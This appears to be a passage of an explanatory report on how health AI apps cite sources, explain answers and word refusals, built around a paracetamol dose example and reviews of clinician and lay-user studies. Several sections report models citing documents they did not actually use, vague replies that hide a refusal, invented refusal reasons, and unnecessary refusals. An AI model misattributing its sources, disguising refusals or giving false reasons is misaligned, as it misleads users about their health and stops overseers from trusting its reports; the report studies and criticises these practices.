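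The paracetamol user needs to know tonight whether the limit is right, so it is enough that the cited leaflet supports it. Whoever maintains the app also needs to know what caused the assistant to give that answer. If the company replaced the leaflet with one that gave a lower limit, an assistant relying on its memory could keep telling people 4 g and cite the new leaflet for it.

The dose rule does better on both counts because a programmer can take the 4,000 mg limit from the NHS leaflet and record that source next to the rule. The leaflet then both supports the limit and is where it came from.

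### How often medical sources support the answer

*Sources of Truth* (2026) collected 1,140 answers to mental health questions and found no citations in 14.5% of ChatGPT's, 7.1% of those from Google's AI Overview and 0.3% of Perplexity's. In English, answers about crisis resources had 9.7 citations on average, and answers about medication had 44.2, which is more than most patients could check.

*When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes three things a reader needs to know about a cited source: whether it exists, whether it supports the particular claim, and whether it suits the reader's situation. Software can check the first fairly easily, but the second is harder. SourceCheckup, an earlier audit of the web pages that language models cite for medical questions, found that half or more of the responses were not fully supported by those pages.

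In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models under easier conditions. They gave 14 models relevant sections of four US guidelines on heart disease and diabetes and asked them 222 questions. The models had to give a word-for-word quotation for each claim. Software checked whether the quotation was in the guideline, allowing for small differences in formatting, and a language model judged whether the quotation supported every detail of the claim.

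| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims fully supported by it | Fully supported after a search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Claude Opus 5 rarely invented a quotation, but it often quoted too little. For example, a quotation that gives only the 4 g limit does not fully support a sentence that also mentions body weight. The missing evidence was usually in the sections the model had received (last column), so a company could fix much of the problem by searching those sections again before showing the answer.

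The requested citation format can also affect how many supported claims a model makes. *Med-V1* (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-5 answer 40 medical questions under seven different citation instructions. Both models made the most supported claims when told to use the Vancouver reference style, and the fewest when told to cite only article identifiers.

Doctors have found similar gaps. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), three physicians rated the sources behind each of 192 answers about skin conditions from a system running on Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta. By majority vote, 80.2% of answers had at least one supporting source, but only 60.6% of individual sources supported the answer. The answer was correct 92.9% of the time when a source supported it and 65.8% of the time when none did. Support is therefore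 a useful but imperfect sign that an answer is right, even if nobody knows whether the source caused the answer.

### Citations chosen after the answer

To find out whether models cite sources by superficial matching, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, which Cohere had trained to cite sources. They copied a few words from the model's answer into a document unrelated to the claim, then asked the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, and in 57% when the model had previously identified it as relevant but had not cited it.

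Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on smaller models and added a control without the copied words. In one case, a model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

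This happened for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on web pages. When the researchers added the words to a document that the model had already cited for something else, the model cited that document 79% to 90% of the time. The control showed that this figure is misleading, because the researchers had selected only documents that the model cited without the added words. Wallat and colleagues reported 55% for documents of this type without such a control, so their figure should be treated with caution.

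These percentages do not measure how many citations are unfaithful overall, because a model that ignores the planted words may still have answered from memory and happened to cite the right document. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models that had been trained further with rewards for correct answers, and found no improvement in their citations. That makes sense, because the reward was the same whether or not a model had used the source it cited.

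A health company can test more directly whether a source caused an answer by editing the source, much as it could edit a guard model's written policy. If it changes the leaflet's limit from 4 g to 3 g and the answer changes too, the assistant is using the leaflet. If the assistant still answers 4 g and cites the edited leaflet, the citation is neither correct nor faithful.

Some products add sources only after the assistant has written its answer. Wallat and colleagues describe such citations as unfaithful by design, since a document added after the answer can't have influenced it. These citations can still be valuable. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* presents a method that splits a finished answer into individual claims, checks each against medical sources and corrects those that fail. When the check changes a claim, the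 source has shaped what the patient reads. For the other claims, the app should present the source as agreeing with the answer, not as the origin of it.

### Sources, uncertainty and escalation instead of written reasons

A 2026 realist review by Zhao and colleagues looked at guardrails in language-model systems for patients who manage a chronic disease themselves. Realist reviews examine what works, for whom and under what conditions. According to Sánchez, the review recommends three safeguards rather than relying on written justifications alone: answers based on identified sources, a clear display of uncertainty, and defined paths for passing a patient to someone who can help. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review, also recommends showing sources and uncertainty, and recommends that developers set triggers in advance for handing over to a human. It found that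 no single safeguard was enough.

This preference is sensible because people can check each of the three without knowing how the model reasoned. A patient can open a source, and an auditor can send test messages to see whether the handover works. For the ibuprofen question, the assistant could cite an NHS page, say that it doesn't know whether the user has a stomach ulcer, and give the NHS 111 helpline number. These details would still be useful even if the father's opinion had influenced the answer.

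Stated uncertainty needs the most testing of the three. If an assistant describes its answers as 90% certain, about nine in ten should be right, and the company has to compare many answers with the facts to check this. In the NHS medication study, overconfidence was one of the five main ways the system failed.

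## What explanations do to the people who read them

Many rules on explanations, including the FDA's exemption for clinical software and the GDPR's right to information, are based on the assumption that a reader who sees the reasons for an output can catch a mistake. Researchers have tested this assumption on clinicians and, more recently, on ordinary users of language models.

### Clinicians and biased advice

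Jabbour and colleagues published one of the largest of these trials in JAMA in 2023. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included chest X-rays. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each clinician assessed two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

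| What the clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 points. Adding explanations recovered only about two of those points, and that small gain could be due to chance. The true effect of the explanations could plausibly be anywhere from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Even a 7.2-point gain would leave the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

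According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations made the bias visible by explicitly highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. An explanation can therefore point to the real problem and still fail to protect the patient, because the reader has to notice the problem and then decide to overrule the model.

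Other imaging studies have found that most of the benefit comes from the prediction itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's predictions. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, not a significant improvement. The review rated eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias.

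Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. Seeing a model's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations that compared parts of each image with earlier examples reduced it to 14.3, which was not a significant further change. Some clinicians did worse with the explanations, and no information collected beforehand, such as years of experience, predicted who would benefit. Average confidence still rose slightly. The model's error was only 9.4 days, so most of these clinicians would probably have done better by relying on it more.

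### Reasons written by a language model

Unlike a heat map, a written explanation can present an argument. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases. One group worked without AI, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

| Format of the advice | Gain in accuracy over no AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
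|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25.0–30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63.3–80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this compared with the list of five diagnoses, but radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, compared with 75%). The benefit to physicians remained after the researchers adjusted statistically for this difference, but disappeared when they included only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format.

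The quality of the reasoning also made little difference. When the diagnosis was correct, radiologists followed it 90.8% of the time if the step-by-step reasoning was sound and 94.0% if it contained errors. They may have recognised the right diagnosis on their own, but these figures do not suggest that they checked each step.

Training and experience do not fully protect doctors from wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%.

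Sánchez reports an even larger effect in a study of 27 radiologists reading mammograms. When a supposed AI system suggested the wrong category, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced readers from 79.7% to 19.8%. The system was simulated and had given only correct suggestions for the first ten images, so these figures may not apply to real clinics.

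A warning about particular answers may work better than an explanation of how the model reached them. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 physicians saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 with deliberate errors in half the cases. Some also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. The signal did not explain how ChatGPT had reached its answer, but it showed physicians which cases to check more carefully. It would fail if the other three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

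Real clinics may also differ from these experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians with and without a chatbot's assistance and found no detectable difference. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show what the physicians would have done if the chatbot had been wrong.

Reviews find that explanations sometimes help. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites a study in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones, but also reports overreliance when explanations were very reassuring or time was short. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. An explanation is therefore most likely to help if it makes checking easier, for example by showing a calculation the reader can redo.

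### How lay readers respond to reasons and sources

Patients are usually less able than clinicians to tell whether an answer is right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults difficult factual questions, some about the human body, with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, links to sources or both. The researchers produced the explanations for wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why those answers were correct.

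| What Theta provided | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(Agreement with wrong answers was high throughout because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations increased agreement whether or not Theta was right. They also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. Participants said they were likely to ask one after 65.3% of wrong answers given without an explanation or sources, but after 27.6% of wrong answers given with an explanation.

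Sources worked better. Participants who saw them agreed more with correct answers and less with wrong ones, even though they clicked on the sources only about a quarter of the time. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers. A health app that cites an NHS leaflet might therefore do better to keep its own commentary short.

People also noticed contradictions. One explanation included the claim that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, then gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. Participants relied less on wrong answers with contradictory explanations than on wrong answers with no explanation. A company that makes its assistant's explanations more consistent could remove a useful warning sign without making the answers more accurate.

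Phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." can also lower people's confidence in a language model and their reliance on it, according to research cited in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026). But an assistant that adds such phrases to every answer would make people doubt good advice too.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, with no measurable drop in people's willingness to overrule wrong advice. The improvement was small, at two to four percentage points, and only just statistically significant.

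In the study by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people 11 points more accurate when Theta was right and 4.6 points less accurate when it was wrong. At those rates, explanations would improve overall accuracy for any assistant that was right more than about 30% of the time. But average accuracy is a poor guide for a dose checker, because the harm from one persuasive explanation of a dangerous answer can outweigh the benefit of many good explanations.

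### Refusals with and without reasons

When a system refuses a request, the reason may be most of what the user gets. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people rate replies to requests that could be harmless or harmful. Participants liked flat refusals least. They rated refusals with reasons higher, particularly for transparency, but the most popular alternative to a full answer was general information without actionable details. This approach more than halved negative reactions compared with flat refusals.

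That last format raises a problem of honesty. Zheng and colleagues define it as deliberately vague, with no sign of a refusal, and write that it creates "an illusion of compliance". A paracetamol user who received a vague paragraph about pain relief might not realise that the app had withheld an answer, and would then have no reason to correct a misread number or phone for help. The app could give the same general information and say what it was leaving out. User preference is also a doubtful standard for guardrails, because participants preferred full answers even when the researchers told them to imagine a malicious purpose.

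Nahar and colleagues tested how users react to repeated refusals. Their 599 participants each saw 18 replies on topics including health, law and finance. Among people who saw two refusals, adding a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. Among those who saw four, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not a significant increase. Participants also preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones.

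The reasons given in this experiment were that the AI "couldn't find sufficient relevant information" or had "found conflicting information". Both were false, because the researchers had written the refusals in advance and rotated the two reasons across the questions. Users were still more satisfied. A company that chooses its refusal notices by satisfaction scores could therefore end up giving reasons unrelated to why it blocked a message.

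### Whether a false explanation is worse than none

In 2021 Babic and colleagues warned in *Science* against relying on after-the-fact explanations of healthcare AI, and Hackstadt's *Beyond Explainability* makes a similar argument. Such explanations can misrepresent how a model reached its output, and even a faithful explanation does not make the output correct. Yet an explanation makes people more likely to trust the output, even though it does not make a flawed system safer.

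In Hackstadt's example, IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended that a patient whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes take a chemotherapy drug meant only for cancers that had. Watson also cited a study showing that the drug worked, which was true but irrelevant to this patient. Like Rudin, Hackstadt prefers models that people can understand directly, but would require thorough validation first. Under Hackstadt's proposal, companies would use post-hoc methods only to audit whole systems, never to explain a prediction to a patient.

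The experiments partly support this. Kim and colleagues found that convincing reasons increase agreement with wrong answers, but Jabbour and colleagues found no sign that explanations made a biased model more harmful. The argument is strongest when lay users receive fluent text they cannot check, and weakest when readers can easily test the explanation, as with the addition in the dose rule.

Menon, Omar and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI*, give a reason for explaining AI decisions that does not depend on catching errors. They compare AI explanations with informed consent, in which a doctor tells a patient about a treatment's risks, benefits and alternatives, partly because patients are entitled to take part in decisions about their own bodies. Explaining an AI's decision could likewise respect the user's dignity, even if it doesn't change what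 the user does. It can also help the user contest the decision or work out what to do next.

These are good reasons to explain, but the first two require the explanation to be true. Giving people an invented reason does not treat them as capable of judging for themselves, and anyone who appeals against a false reason will be arguing about the wrong thing. An app that cannot explain a block can still advise the user on what to do next, because advice such as "Don't take the two tablets" is useful whatever caused the block.

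Like a post-hoc explanation from an AI system, a doctor's account of a diagnosis may be partly a justification put together afterwards, as Menon and colleagues acknowledge. But a patient can question the doctor or get a second opinion, and doctors who treat patients disrespectfully risk their reputations. Software developers have no comparable professional norms, so regulators have more reason to ask them for evidence.

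Informed consent also shows how a duty to explain can go wrong. Hospitals often use long consent forms to protect themselves from liability, and patients sign them unread. Menon and colleagues recommend that regulators ask for evidence that users understand the explanations. They also cite a study in which developers easily satisfied the wording of an explanation policy with poor explanations.

### Distress and security

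The refusal experiments recruited paid participants online, who were not asking about their own emergencies. The American Medical Association's ethics code, which Menon and colleagues discuss, gives some guidance for harder cases. Under the code, doctors should assess how much information a patient can take in at the time, and may provide it gradually as long as they are truthful. Ankolekar reports that between 22% and 58% of people in the EU have difficulty finding, understanding or using health information, and that too much technical detail can make patients defer to the doctor.

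For a frightened user, the notice should therefore begin with what to do and how to reach a person. The reason can follow in one sentence, with more detail available on request. If a guard model has flagged a possible suicide risk, the app should not show a probability or tell the user what they intend, because the model may be wrong. "Something in your message made us concerned about your safety" is true and leaves the user room to explain.

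Detailed reasons can also weaken a guardrail, because information that helps an honest user correct a mistake may help someone else reword a dangerous request until it gets through. How much to reveal depends on whether the rule is already public, like the paracetamol limit, and how much harm a successful evasion could do. Security can justify leaving out detail, but the reason given must still be true. For requests about weapons, a company could reasonably name only the general category and offer a human review, while giving auditors the full record. Menon and colleagues support this separation by recommending different explanations for different readers.

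### Two notices for the paracetamol user

Suppose the company is choosing between two notices for the version of the app with the dose rule. The first is typical of a general-purpose chatbot:

> I'm sorry, but I can't help with this request because it may be unsafe. Please speak to a healthcare professional.

The second is specific to the calculation:

> Please don't take the two extra tablets. You told us you have taken eight 500 mg tablets today. Two more would make 5,000 mg, and the limit for adults is 4,000 mg in 24 hours. Contact NHS 111 for advice, and mention any cold or flu remedies you have taken. If we have misread your message, you can correct the numbers here.

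The first notice is true, but it would be true of almost any block. It includes no warning against taking the tablets. Someone who has seen several unnecessary refusals might assume this is another one and take the tablets anyway.

The second notice is longer, but it puts the instruction first, so a user who stops reading after one sentence still knows what to do. Users can also check the numbers, and a link to the NHS page would let them check the limit. Some people need a lower limit than 4,000 mg, which is one reason to send users to NHS 111 instead of just telling them to wait.

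The company should test both notices by asking readers what they would do that night and why they think the app stopped them. Satisfaction scores would not be enough, because people responded well to invented reasons.

If a guard model had blocked the message instead, the company could keep the instruction, the limit and the phone number in the second notice, but it should present them as medical advice and not as the cause of the block. It could add, "An automated safety check stopped your message, and we can't tell you exactly why."
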